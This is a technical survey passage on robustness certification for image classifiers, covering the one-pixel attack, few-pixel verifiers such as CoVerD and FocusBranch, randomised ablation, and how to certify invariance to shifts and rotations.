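Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, try to protect existing networks by rejecting suspicious inputs. If altering an image by ε changes the network's answer, the altered image must lie within ε of the decision boundary, so its margin is at most L√2 · ε. Rejecting every input with a margin up to that value would catch all such changes. For an ordinary network they have to estimate L around each input, and the guarantee holds only where the estimate is high enough. In tests on CIFAR-10 with VGG16, an ordinary image network, their detectors rejected every adversarial example within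 the size limit, but the guarantee covered only 62 to 82 per cent of them. False alarms are a serious problem at larger ε. At ε = 0.5, one detector rejected 93.6 per cent of unaltered images, or 32.2 per cent after adversarial training of the network.

### How people misread certificates

A certified answer can still be wrong, though people may take the certificate as a sign that it is correct. In the ImageNet test by Zargarbashi and colleagues, full smoothing certified 70.06 per cent of the images at radius 0.14, but only 56.08 per cent were both certified and correctly classified, so about one in five certified answers was wrong. A user who sees only the certificate cannot tell which answers are wrong.

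A certificate also covers only the kinds of change it specifies. With colour values rescaled from 0–255 to 0–1, an ℓ2 radius of 1 allows a change of 255 to one value, of 25 to each of 100 values or of 8 to each of 1,000. It does not cover a change of 1 to every value in an ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, because that change has an ℓ2 size of √150,528/255 ≈ 1.52. Turning one black pixel white is also outside the radius, since it changes three values by 255 each and has an ℓ2 size of 1.73. A slight rotation can cause a much larger change. Guarantees for other kinds of change need other methods, such as randomised ablation, which hides most of the pixels instead of adding noise to them.

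A radius of 1 or 3 is also small for images of this size. Two unrelated photographs whose values typically differ by a quarter of the full range are about 97 apart. A change of size 3, the largest radius in the comparison above, alters each value by about 2 on the scale from 0 to 255 if spread evenly over the picture, which few people would notice. The RobustBench attacks on ImageNet networks may change each value by up to 4, which amounts to an ℓ2 size of up to 6.1, about twice that largest radius.

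## A full worked case: changing one pixel

A 32 by 32 colour image has about 17 billion variants that differ from it in a single pixel. *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) showed that searching a tiny fraction of these variants often finds one that changes a network's answer. Other researchers have since proved, for particular networks and images, that no one-pixel change alters the answer.

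### The search

Gradient attacks do not suit this perturbation set. A gradient describes the effect of very small changes, but here the attacker may change a pixel by any amount and must also choose which pixel. Su and colleagues used differential evolution, which improves a population of guesses by combining them. This method needs only the network's probability for each class, so the attacker does not have to know the weights.

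Each guess, or candidate, consists of five numbers: the pixel's column and row, and its new red, green and blue values. The search has five steps:

1. Create 400 candidates with random positions and colours.
2. Apply each candidate to the image, run the network and record the probability of the wrong class that the attacker wants.
3. For each candidate, the parent, pick three candidates a, b and c at random and create a child: a + 0.5(b − c).
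4. Run the network on the child's version of the image. If the wanted class gets a higher probability than it did with the parent, the child replaces the parent.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 up to 100 times, or until the probability of the wanted class exceeds 50 per cent.

The paper prints b + c in the third step but calls the formula the usual one, which uses b − c. Suppose a is (10, 12, 200, 30, 90), b is (14, 8, 120, 50, 70) and c is (6, 20, 100, 90, 30). Half of b − c is (4, −6, 10, −20, 20), and adding this to a gives the child (14, 6, 210, 10, 110). The steps are large while the candidates are far apart and get smaller as the candidates converge. Because each child competes only with its own parent, the search can explore several promising regions at once.

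A full search runs the network about 40,000 times, testing about one in 425,000 of the variants. In their main test, Su and colleagues ran nine searches per image, one for each wrong class, and counted the attack as a success if any search succeeded.

### Reading the success rates

Su and colleagues attacked three image classifiers, with 500 images for each. They used two versions of the CIFAR-10 test set.

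| Network | Altered images, differential evolution | Altered images, random changes | Original images, differential evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| All convolutional network | 68.7% | 49.7% | 22.6% |
| Network in Network | 72.9% | 41.7% | 35.2% |
| VGG16 | 63.5% | 15.6% | 31.4% |

The altered images come from Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. Its version of the test set has 300,000 images, including rotated, clipped and blurred ones and some with a few random bad pixels. Su and colleagues also attacked images that the network had misclassified, apparently treating the network's own answer as the true label, so a "success" could turn a wrong answer into the right one. For the last column they used only correctly classified images from the original test set, so its rates are the ones that fit the usual definition of an adversarial example. The average of the three rates falls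 from 68.4 to 29.7 per cent.

The misclassified images may not account for the whole difference. The original images contain less noise, which makes the networks more accurate and more confident. Su and colleagues also made small changes to two of the networks between the tests. VGG16 was the hardest network to fool on the altered images but not on the originals, so the ranking also depends on the choice of images. With 500 images per network, each rate has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

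The first preprint, from October 2017, reported a success rate of 73.8 per cent, with an average confidence of 98.7 per cent in the wrong answers. In the later version, the average confidence is 73 per cent on the altered images and 57 per cent on the originals. The higher success rates are still cited. Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, give a rate of up to 68 per cent on CIFAR-10 without mentioning that the images were altered.

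Random changes to a single pixel also fooled the networks surprisingly often, especially the all convolutional network. Any estimate of how common the harmful variants are depends on how many random changes Su and colleagues tried, and the paper is inconsistent about this. It gives 100 tries per image, but also 80,000 evaluations for both methods. If 100 random tries have an even chance of fooling the network on some image, about 120 million of that image's 17 billion variants are harmful. If an even chance takes 80,000 tries, only about 150,000 are harmful.

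Su and colleagues also attacked AlexNet, an older ImageNet classifier, on 150 photographs of 227 by 227 pixels. They succeeded on 24 of them (16.0 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 10 to 23 per cent). The average confidence in the wrong answers was only 22.9 per cent, partly because this search lowered the probability of the right class without raising the probability of any particular wrong class. The photographs have 50 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image, but Su and colleagues did not search for longer, so a longer search might have succeeded more often.

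All these success rates are lower limits on the share of images that have a harmful variant, because the search can miss one. On the altered images, the attack succeeded on 86.5 per cent when it could change three pixels and on 86.3 per cent when it could change five. Every three-pixel change is also allowed under a limit of five, so for a given network and set of images, the true share cannot fall when the limit rises from three to five. The search must therefore have missed some harmful variants in the five-pixel test, unless the two tests used different networks. The paper contradicts itself on whether they did.

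### Whether small changes have to add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples by the accumulation of many small changes. Su and colleagues reply that accumulation may not be needed to explain them, since altering one pixel changes the network's classification of many images.

Small changes adding up across the input cannot explain these cases. In the earlier example of a linear score with 3,072 weights of about 0.01, small shifts in every colour value moved the score by 0.96. Changing one pixel's three values by their full range would move it by only about 0.03. If a single pixel changes the answer, the network must respond unusually strongly to that pixel, or the margin must already have been very small.

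However, the change to that one pixel is large. Successful attacks on the three CIFAR-10 networks changed each of its colour values by an average of 123 to 145 on a scale from 0 to 255. The accumulation of small changes also remains a plausible explanation for attacks that alter every pixel slightly. In the paper's comparison, one such attack, the one-step gradient attack, had success rates of 93.7 per cent on Network in Network and 90.9 per cent on VGG16, compared with 35.2 and 31.4 per cent for the one-pixel attack. Many images that resisted the one-pixel attack would therefore probably be misclassified after small changes to many pixels.

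Small effects may also add up inside the network. A convolution that uses a 3 by 3 grid of weights spreads a change in one pixel to nine positions, and a second such layer spreads it to 25. Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, traced this spread by comparing a ResNet's activity on original and altered CIFAR-10 images, layer by layer. In one successful attack, changing one pixel strongly affected more than a quarter of the positions in the last layer.

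The spread does not explain why some attacks succeed and others fail. Of 1,000 attacks, 318 succeeded, and the average spread looked much the same for successes and failures. One failed change spread at least as strongly as a successful one and lowered the network's confidence in the right answer from 99 to 52 per cent. Another failed change spread in a similar way but lowered that confidence only from 100 to 99 per cent.

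Position mattered more. Vargas and Su applied the colour change from a successful attack to other pixels of the same image. It rarely worked on a pixel chosen at random, but worked much more often on one of the eight pixels surrounding the original one. They conclude that the weakness lies in the small regions of the image to which the network's units respond, not in individual pixels.

### Networks that few researchers have tested

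Morshed and colleagues reviewed 32 studies published between October 2017 and February 2026. Most tested convolutional networks on small images, such as those in MNIST and CIFAR-10. Only four used highly varied data, and only two came with complete code.

The largest gap concerns vision transformers. Almost none of the 32 studies used a standard method to measure one-pixel attacks on them, or on the image-processing parts of models that combine images and text. The reviewers warn that this gap is not evidence that the newer networks are more robust or more fragile. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and relates them through attention, so findings about how a change spreads through convolutions may not apply to it.

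The review also describes faster attacks. One needs a third as many runs of the network as differential evolution, and another is 57 times faster. Some studies report success in practical settings, including a rate of 91 per cent for one-pixel changes meant to stop a cancer-detection network from recognising dividing cells. These rates do not show which attack is best, because the studies used different images, networks and definitions of success.

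### Why the usual certificates miss this case

Turning a black pixel white is a change of size 1 in the ℓ∞ norm and √3, or about 1.73, in the ℓ2 norm, which is larger than the usual certificates cover. Even changing each of the pixel's colour values by 123 out of 255 gives an ℓ2 size of 0.84, twice the larger of the two radii at which the LipNeXt paper reports certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

An ℓ2 certificate with a radius above 1.73 would cover every one-pixel change. Randomised smoothing has produced certificates of radius 2 for some ImageNet photographs. But such a certificate must also cover every other change up to that size, including changes spread over all 150,528 values, which is much more than the one-pixel question requires. The required radius also grows with the number of pixels changed. Recolouring five pixels can have an ℓ2 size of √15, or about 3.87.

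### Bounding a few-pixel change exactly

If only one pixel of a 28 by 28 greyscale image may change, an assessor can test every variant. A verifier can also split the problem into 784 proofs, one per pixel, each of which lets that pixel take any value from 0 to 1 and keeps the others fixed. A 32 by 32 colour image needs 1,024 proofs, each with three free values.

This approach soon becomes impractical when more pixels may change. A 28 by 28 image has 306,936 pairs of pixels, about 80 million sets of three, 16 billion sets of four and 2.4 trillion sets of five. The verifier therefore needs bounds that cover many sets at once.

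Suppose an image has five greyscale pixels, and a verifier has already found a linear function that is never higher than the network's margin:

g = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 3x₄ + x₅ + 4.

The original image is (0.5, 0.2, 1, 0.9, 0), where g is 2.6. Each pixel may take any value from 0 to 1, and an attacker may change any three. The next table gives the most that changing each pixel can lower g.

| Pixel | Original value | Worst new value | Effect on g |
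|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 | 0 | −1.0 |
| x₂ | 0.2 | 1 | −0.8 |
| x₃ | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| x₄ | 0.9 | 1 | −0.3 |
| x₅ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The worst three-pixel change uses the three largest reductions, which add up to 2.3. The exact minimum of g is therefore 2.6 − 2.3 = 0.3. This is positive, so no change to three pixels can alter the answer. For a colour image, the verifier first adds the effects of each pixel's three colour values, then picks the worst pixels in the same way.

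Because an ordinary verifier works with a box, in which every pixel can vary at once, it adds up all five reductions. They total 2.6, so the lower bound on g is 0 and the proof fails.

### Covering many sets of pixels at once

The box method can still succeed if the verifier divides the pixels into overlapping groups. In the example, four groups of four pixels are enough:

| Pixels free to change | Lowest value of g |
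|---|---|
| x₂, x₃, x₄, x₅ | 1.0 |
| x₁, x₃, x₄, x₅ | 0.8 |
| x₁, x₂, x₄, x₅ | 0.5 |
| x₁, x₂, x₃, x₅ | 0.3 |

Any set of three pixels leaves out at least one of x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄, so all three belong to one of these groups. Since g stays positive in every group, four proofs cover all ten sets.

Mathematicians call such a collection of groups a covering design. It consists of blocks of k items, chosen so that every set of t items lies inside at least one block. A classic example has seven items and seven blocks of three: 123, 146, 157, 247, 256, 345 and 367. Together they contain all 21 pairs of items.

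*Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) explains how Calzone, a verifier from 2023, applies covering designs to neural networks. Calzone first runs a fast box verifier on random blocks of different sizes to estimate how often it succeeds and how long it takes. Larger blocks cover more sets but are harder to prove, so Calzone uses these estimates to choose the sizes that should take the least time overall. It then runs the box verifier on every block and divides any block that fails into smaller ones. If a block of only t pixels still fails, a slower mixed-integer solver either completes the proof or finds an adversarial example. The procedure is sound and complete, but with five pixels it often exceeded its limit of five hours per image.

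Much of that time went on coverings with too many blocks. For five pixels, Calzone's coverings were on average 8.4 times as large as a theoretical minimum for blocks of equal size. Shapira and colleagues reduced the number of blocks with a new verifier, CoVerD. Geometry provides very compact coverings, but only for certain numbers of pixels, so CoVerD takes one designed for more pixels than the image has and deletes the surplus pixels from every block. The remaining blocks differ in size but still cover every set. For five pixels, these coverings were on average 15 per cent smaller than the minimum for equal blocks, which is possible because that minimum does not apply to blocks of different sizes.

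In one run, CoVerD had to prove that no change to four pixels could alter a network's answer on an MNIST digit. It compared two coverings:

| Average block size | Number of blocks | Success rate at about that size | Predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 pixels | 292,561 | 94% | 21 minutes |
| 41 pixels | 137,561 | 66% | 28 minutes |

CoVerD chose the first covering, although it had more blocks, because fewer of them would need dividing. It completed the proof in 23.5 minutes on eight graphics processors, calling the box verifier 659,326 times instead of once for each of the 16 billion sets, and never needed the mixed-integer solver. For images that turned out to be robust, CoVerD was on average 2.8 times as fast as Calzone with four pixels and 5.1 times as fast with five.

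### The convex hull of few-pixel changes

CoVerD still allows every pixel in a block to change at once, although the attacker may change only a few of them. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) replaces the box with the exact calculation from the example, which adds up only the worst t effects. Earlier verifiers used this calculation for greyscale images, and the new version also handles colour.

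Their main theorem describes the convex hull of the few-pixel changes, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains them all. For an image of three greyscale pixels, the one-pixel variants form three line segments that cross at the original. If no pixel starts at 0 or 1, their hull is a solid with eight faces. The hull also contains images in which several pixels have changed a little. A linear function reaches its minimum over a hull at one of the corners, and every corner here is a permitted change, so its minimum over the few-pixel changes is the same as its minimum over their hull.

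According to the theorem, the hull is the overlap of two simpler shapes. One is the box, which keeps every value in its normal range. The other is a polytope, a shape with flat faces, which limits the total change. Each pixel's change counts as a fraction of the largest change possible for that pixel in the same direction, and the total is the sum of these fractions. In the example, moving x₂ from 0.2 to 0.6 counts as one half, because x₂ could have risen by 0.8. The total can be at most t, the number of pixels the attacker may change.

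Using only one of the two shapes gives a weaker bound:

| Pixels changed | Exact minimum of g | Bound from the box | Bound from the polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.4 |

With three changes, the polytope allows x₁ alone to change by the whole total of 1.5, so it can fall from 0.5 to −1. The bound of −0.4 comes from this image, which is impossible because no pixel can be darker than 0.

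The polytope's weakness is surprising because its volume is almost the same as the hull's. By their formula, it is only 0.6 per cent larger with 20 pixels and a limit of three changes. But a linear function reaches its minimum at a corner, and the polytope's sharp corners extend far beyond the hull despite containing very little volume. In tests with limits of five and six pixels, even the box gave better results than the polytope.

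CoVerD ran 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast on its hardest robust cases when it used the exact calculation. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen also tried the calculation on whole images, without dividing the pixels into blocks. The table gives their results for changes to one pixel on the first 100 test images. The number of robust images comes from Calzone. PGD marks networks trained against projected gradient descent.

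| Dataset and network | Correctly classified | Robust to any one-pixel change | Proved by the calculation alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, PGD | 99 | 97 | 94 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 98 | 95 | 36 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 97 | 94 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, medium convolutional, PGD | 86 | 83 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, PGD | 70 | 61 | 0 |

For the CIFAR-10 network, Calzone proved that 61 of the 70 correctly classified images have no adversarial example one pixel away. The other nine, or 13 per cent, are vulnerable. Su and colleagues found a larger share, 22.6 to 35.2 per cent, by searching, but they tested different networks. The network in the table is small, was trained to resist attacks and misclassifies 30 of the 100 unaltered images.

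The calculation is exact for a linear function, but on its own it proved none of those 61 cases. It loses accuracy by replacing the network's ReLUs with straight lines, a very poor approximation when any pixel in the image may change. The proof must also cover the whole hull, including images in which ten pixels each move a tenth of the way to white, so it requires more than robustness to one-pixel changes. Using smaller blocks reduces both problems.

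### FocusBranch

Deng, He and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUSBRANCH*, added another way to divide the problem. CoVerD's blocks must contain all the changed pixels, whereas FocusBranch can also specify only some of them and let the others be anywhere in the image.

In the five-pixel example, suppose that x₄ must be one of the three changed pixels. Changing it lowers g by at most 0.3 and uses up one of the three changes, so the largest total decrease is now 0.3 + 1.0 + 0.8 = 2.1, and the minimum of g rises from 0.3 to 0.5. In a real network, a smaller set also allows more accurate approximations of the ReLUs, so the bound may improve further.

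When up to five pixels can change, FocusBranch can start with one proof for the whole image. If that fails, it tries one proof for each pixel that might be among the five. In a 28 by 28 image, each successful proof rules out about 15.5 billion sets of five. Where a proof fails, FocusBranch fixes a second pixel, then a third, and skips any combination that an earlier proof already covers. It can also use covering designs, as CoVerD does, and it first tests a sample of subproblems to predict which plan will be fastest. Like Calzone, it passes the hardest remaining cases to a mixed-integer solver.

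Deng and colleagues compared FocusBranch with the improved version of CoVerD on changes to five pixels. They used 100 images for each of 11 networks and allowed 30 minutes per image. Before the comparison, they ran an attack and excluded every image with a known adversarial example within five pixels.

| Networks | Images tested | Correct, with no known attack | Proved by FocusBranch | Proved by improved CoVerD |
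|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six fully connected | 600 | 421 | 367 (87.2%) | 179 (42.5%) |
| Five convolutional | 500 | 319 | 274 (85.9%) | 196 (61.4%) |

The percentages cover only the images that remained after the attack. Over all the images tested, FocusBranch's results give a certified accuracy of 61 per cent for the fully connected networks and 55 per cent for the convolutional ones. The true robust accuracies are at most 70 and 64 per cent, because the networks misclassified the other images either before or after the attack altered them.

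The comparison favours FocusBranch in two ways. First, five of the six fully connected networks were specially trained to resist few-pixel changes. On the sixth, FocusBranch proved only 69 per cent of the remaining cases, although the improved CoVerD proved just 13 per cent. Second, FocusBranch can process many subproblems together on a graphics processor, and the other program cannot. On the convolutional networks, FocusBranch seldom used its new way of dividing the problem, so much of its advantage there probably comes from parallel processing.

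### Limits on networks and images

The five-pixel results cover only MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which contain small greyscale images. For CIFAR-10, Deng and colleagues tested ten images, allowing changes to at most three pixels. The network classified nine correctly, and five of those had no known adversarial example. FocusBranch proved that four of those five had none, taking about five minutes per image on average.

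Proofs also become harder as the limit rises. With a limit of six pixels, FocusBranch proved between 8.5 and 88.7 per cent of the remaining cases, depending on the network. Most of the networks have fewer than 5,000 units. The largest has 34,688, and Deng and colleagues tested it on only ten images, with a limit of three pixels and an hour per image. FocusBranch completed proofs for eight of the nine images that the network classified correctly.

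ImageNet photographs are far beyond this range. A 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels and about 2.6 × 10²¹ possible sets of five pixels, a billion times as many as an MNIST digit. The VGG-16 proofs in the 2026 verification competition included some for changes to a single pixel, but a proof for one chosen pixel doesn't cover changes to the other 50,175.

### Hiding most of the pixels

Randomised ablation, which Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi proposed in 2020, does not require analysing the network. It keeps a small random selection of pixels, hides the rest and runs the network on the result. It repeats this many times with new selections and returns the network's most common answer.

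A changed pixel can affect the vote only if it is in the selection. If the program keeps k of d pixels and an attacker changes r of them, the probability that a selection includes at least one changed pixel is

Δ = 1 − C(d − r, k) / C(d, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The attack can lower the winning class's share of the vote by at most Δ. If that share is above 1/2 + Δ on the original image, it stays above 1/2 after the attack, and the answer cannot change.

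Suppose the program keeps 45 of an MNIST image's 784 pixels. For one changed pixel, Δ is 45/784, or 5.7 per cent, so the winning class needs more than 55.7 per cent of the vote. For five changed pixels, Δ is 25.6 per cent, so it needs more than 75.6 per cent. The program has to estimate the vote share from a sample, as in randomised smoothing, so each certificate has a small probability of being false.

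Neither the number of possible pixel sets nor the size of the network matters here. If the program keeps 2,000 of the 50,176 pixels in an ImageNet photograph, Δ for five changed pixels is only about 18 per cent. But the network must then classify the photograph from 4 per cent of its pixels, and every prediction requires many runs. As with smoothing, the guarantee applies only to the vote, so an ordinary network still needs a verifier such as CoVerD or FocusBranch.

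## Stating, building in and checking invariance

Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can change nearly every pixel value, although people see the same picture. Certificates for small ℓ2 changes or for changes to a few pixels therefore rarely cover such a shift. Developers can instead build a network whose answer cannot depend on the shift, and an assessor can check a whole range of shifts or rotations directly.

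### One answer for a whole family of images

A group is a set of transformations that includes doing nothing, a way to undo each member, and the result of applying any two members in turn. Rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group. Rotations of at most 10 degrees do not form a group, because rotating by 8 degrees twice gives a rotation of 16 degrees.

A function f is invariant under a group if

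f(gx) = f(x) for every input x and every transformation g in the group.

A function f is equivariant to a transformation g if f(gx) = g f(x), which means that transforming the input transforms the output in the same way. A classifier should usually be invariant to shifts, since a dog is still a dog on the left of the picture. A network that draws an outline around the dog should be equivariant, because the outline has to move with the dog.

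The orbit of an image consists of all the images that the group can turn it into. An invariant network gives the same answer on the whole orbit, so an assessor can learn all of its answers there from a single run. In a cyclic shift, pixels that leave the image on one side reappear on the opposite side. A 224 by 224 image has up to 50,176 cyclic shifts, and an assessor of an ordinary network would have to test each one. If the correct label is the same throughout the orbit, one labelled image is enough to check whether all of the invariant network's answers there are right.

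### Augmentation, averaging and equivariant layers

The easiest way to encourage invariance is data augmentation, which adds transformed copies of the training images to the training set. It can be used with any transformation, but it does not guarantee invariance, because the network's output may still change when a new image is transformed. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, argue that augmented networks learn invariance only for images very similar to those in the training set.

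Averaging over the group does give a guarantee. The program runs the network on every transformed version of the image and averages the scores. Suppose there are two classes, the first is correct, and the network's margins for it on the four quarter-turns are 2.0, 0.4, −1.0 and 1.2. On its own, the network is wrong on the third version. The average margin is 0.65, so the averaged network gives the first class for all four. The proof takes one line. If F is the original score, F̄ is the average and h is any quarter-turn, then

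F̄(hx) = ¼ Σ F(ghx) = ¼ Σ F(gx) = F̄(x),

where the sums run over the four quarter-turns g. The second step holds because gh also takes each of the four values exactly once.

Averaging gives every version of an image the same answer, but that answer may be wrong. With margins of 0.4, −1.0, −1.2 and 0.2, the average is −0.4, so the averaged network is wrong on all four versions, including two that the original network got right. Averaging also takes one run per transformation, so it can only approximate invariance to all angles. An alternative that needs less computation is to put each image in a standard position first, for example by turning it until its brightest quarter is at the top left, and then run the network once. Any rule works if it picks the same image for every version in the orbit. Ties for the brightest quarter need care, because a tiny change in brightness could then turn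 the image by 90 degrees.

Developers can also build invariance into the layers. A convolution applies the same grid of weights at every position to produce a map of responses, so shifting the input shifts the map. If every layer does this and the last step sums each map over all positions, shifting the image does not change the totals. To handle quarter-turns, a layer can apply each grid of weights in four orientations. A quarter-turn of the image then rotates the four maps and changes their order, but the total over positions and orientations stays the same. Taco Cohen and Max Welling introduced networks of this kind in 2016. Their invariance holds for every input and any values of the weights, so it does not depend on training.

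### Why ordinary convolutional networks are not shift-invariant

Most convolutional networks break this argument by subsampling, which means keeping only some positions of a map to save computation. Suppose a unit detects corners and responds with 5 at the exact position of a corner and 0 elsewhere. With the corner at position 3, the map for positions 0 to 7 is

0, 0, 0, 5, 0, 0, 0, 0.

A layer that keeps only the even positions discards the 5, so the total is 0. If the image shifts by one pixel, the corner moves to position 4, the layer keeps the 5, and the total is 5.

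Blurring the map before subsampling helps keep the total the same after a shift. If each value becomes half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour, the map is 0, 0, 1.25, 2.5, 1.25, 0, 0, 0. The values at the even positions add up to 2.5 both before and after the shift. This is an instance of the sampling theorem, which requires samples at least twice as frequent as the fastest variation in a signal. Azulay and Weiss proved that the total is the same for every shift if the map meets this condition.

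Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, added such blurring to several standard networks, which made them more stable and more accurate on ImageNet. The invariance is still not exact, because the ReLUs in later layers create new sharp edges. Removing subsampling altogether would solve the problem, but training and using the network would then take far more computation (Sundaramoorthi and Wang, 2019, *Translation Insensitive CNNs*). In InceptionResNetV2, a large image classifier, the subsampling steps together keep one position in 60 in each direction, so Azulay and Weiss expect exact invariance for only 1 in 3,600 shifts.

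Realistic shifts also lose information at the edges of the image. When a camera turns slightly, one column of pixels leaves the picture and a new one enters on the other side. The lost column cannot be recovered from the new picture, so these shifts do not form a group, and the proofs for cyclic shifts do not apply to them.

### Measured sensitivity to shifts

Azulay and Weiss applied one-pixel changes to 1,000 ImageNet photographs without searching for changes that would cause errors. When they shrank each photograph, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel, the network's answer changed on up to about 30 per cent of images, depending on the network. The black background was unlike the training images, but with ordinary crops the answer still changed on between 5 and 14 per cent of images for two versions each of VGG16 and ResNet-50.

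Newer networks are more stable. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) applied realistic shifts to 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The table includes DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on a very large collection of images, and AFC, a convolutional network built to be invariant to cyclic shifts.

| Network | Accuracy | Answer changes, random 1-pixel shift | Answer changes, worst 1-pixel shift | Answer changes, worst shift with a limit of 9 pixels |
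|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 5.5% | 13.6% | 30.2% |
| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 2.4% | 6.6% | 15.8% |
| AFC | 74.9% | 1.0% | 2.7% | 12.3% |
| DINOv2 with crop selection | 82.7% | 0.5% | 1.3% | 10.1% |

Since AFC is invariant to cyclic shifts, its remaining changes come from the edges of the image. Counting only changes in the class label misses some of the instability. Many systems use DINOv2's internal description of an image rather than a class, for example to find similar pictures. For 37.6 per cent of the images, a one-pixel shift could change which of 1,300 pictures of the same class DINOv2 ranked as most similar.

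The last row shows a remedy that needs no retraining. A fixed formula scores every possible crop of the photograph, and the network classifies only the crop with the highest score. Two photographs that differ by a small shift have most of their crops in common. If the same crop scores highest in both, the network receives identical input and must produce the same output. The formula does not need to find the object, and even a nearly random one works. The method fails when the highest-scoring crop lies at the edge of the photograph and the shift removes it.

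Vision transformers have a further difficulty, because a shift of one pixel changes the contents of every image patch. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) redesigned the XCiT transformer to avoid this. Its attention multiplies pairs of channels and adds up the products over all positions. A shift moves both channels together, so the sums do not change. They also filtered the maps around each subsampling step and non-linear unit. For comparison, they tested adaptive sampling, which uses the map's contents to choose which positions to keep, so that it keeps the same values after a shift.

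| Version of XCiT-Small | Accuracy, unshifted images | Accuracy, worst whole-pixel shift | Accuracy, worst half-pixel shift | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.0% | 70.9% | 71.3% | 69 hours |
| Adaptive sampling | 81.3% | 81.3% | 78.2% | 98 hours |
| Alias-free | 81.8% | 81.3% | 81.1% | 487 hours |

Each worst case covers 169 cyclic shifts, of up to 6 pixels in the whole-pixel test and up to 3 in the half-pixel test. Michaeli and Soudry tried all 169, so these figures are exact for the images and shifts they tested, whereas accuracy under an ordinary attack is only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy. A random whole-pixel shift left the standard network's answer unchanged on 91.4 per cent of images, but choosing the worst of the 169 shifts lowered its accuracy by 11 points.

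Models that answer questions about pictures are sensitive too. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, shifted 560 pictures sideways by up to 16 pixels. At least one shift changed the answer for 19 per cent of the pictures with GPT-4o and 17 per cent with Gemini 2.0 Flash, two older commercial models. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, found a similar share, 16.8 per cent, for the newer but small Qwen3-VL-2B. In their tests, shifts turned 694 right answers into wrong ones and 618 wrong answers into right ones, so accuracy hardly changed. An assessor who compared only accuracy before and after would have missed most of the instability. Larger models were more accurate but no more stable. Both studies used cyclic shifts, which leave an unnatural seam in the picture.

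### Certificates for a range of angles

An assessor can try 169 shifts one by one, but a range of angles contains infinitely many rotations. A verifier can cover them all if it has bounds on every pixel of the rotated image. To rotate an image, a program finds the point in the original that corresponds to each new pixel. That point usually falls between four original pixels, so the program takes a weighted average of them, which is called bilinear interpolation. As the angle increases, the value of each new pixel follows a curve.

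The simplest bounds are the lowest and highest value that each pixel reaches. But these also allow images in which every pixel comes from a different angle. DeepG, a system by Balunovic, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, instead places one straight line below each curve and one above it. The lines depend on the angle, which is the same for all pixels, so they exclude many of these impossible images. DeepG finds the lower line in three steps:

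1. Calculate the pixel's value at several angles, and find the line that fits most closely beneath those points.
2. Bound how far the curve could dip below the line between the sampled angles. This uses a limit on how fast the gap between them can change. If the gap changes by at most 2 per radian, for example, it changes by at most 0.02 within 0.01 radians of an angle that the program has checked.
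3. Lower the line by that amount.

Balunovic and colleagues work through the value of one pixel as a handwritten digit is rotated by an angle φ from 0 to 45 degrees (0.785 radians). At 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians, the pixel's values are 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. The first step gives the line 1.07 − 0.90φ, which passes through the first and last of these points. This line is not a valid lower bound, because at 45 degrees it is at 0.36 and the pixel's value is 0.30. The second step shows that the pixel's value is never more than 0.10 below the line, so lowering the line to 0.97 − 0.90φ makes it valid for every angle in the range. A verifier then propagates the lines through the network, as it does with other linear bounds.

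For rotations of up to 30 degrees either way on MNIST, DeepG certified 87.8 per cent of the correctly classified images, while a method using separate intervals for each pixel certified 7.1 per cent. For rotations of up to 10 degrees on CIFAR-10, DeepG certified 87.8 per cent and the interval method 28.4 per cent. Combinations of changes are harder to certify. When Balunovic and colleagues allowed small changes of size, angle, brightness and contrast together on MNIST, DeepG certified 34.0 per cent and the interval method none.

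Later programs are faster or more precise. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) replaces the straight lines with bent ones, which follow the curves more closely. Super-DeepG, from *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026), keeps the straight lines but checks an even grid of angles, so a graphics processor can handle all the pixels at once. On MNIST, with rotations of up to 30 degrees, both DeepG and Super-DeepG certified 98 of 100 images. DeepG took 211 seconds per image and Super-DeepG took 0.4 seconds, although DeepG ran without a graphics processor. On CIFAR-10, with rotations of up to 10 degrees, both certified 65 of 100 images, and the network classified 74 of them correctly without rotation.

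Much of Super-DeepG's precision comes from dividing the range of angles into small pieces, because a short piece of a curve is closer to a straight line. It certified 98 of the MNIST images with pieces of 1 degree, but 86 with pieces of 6 degrees. Larger images remain difficult. On TinyImageNet, it certified 18 per cent of images for rotations of up to 5 degrees, with a network that had no special training for rotations.

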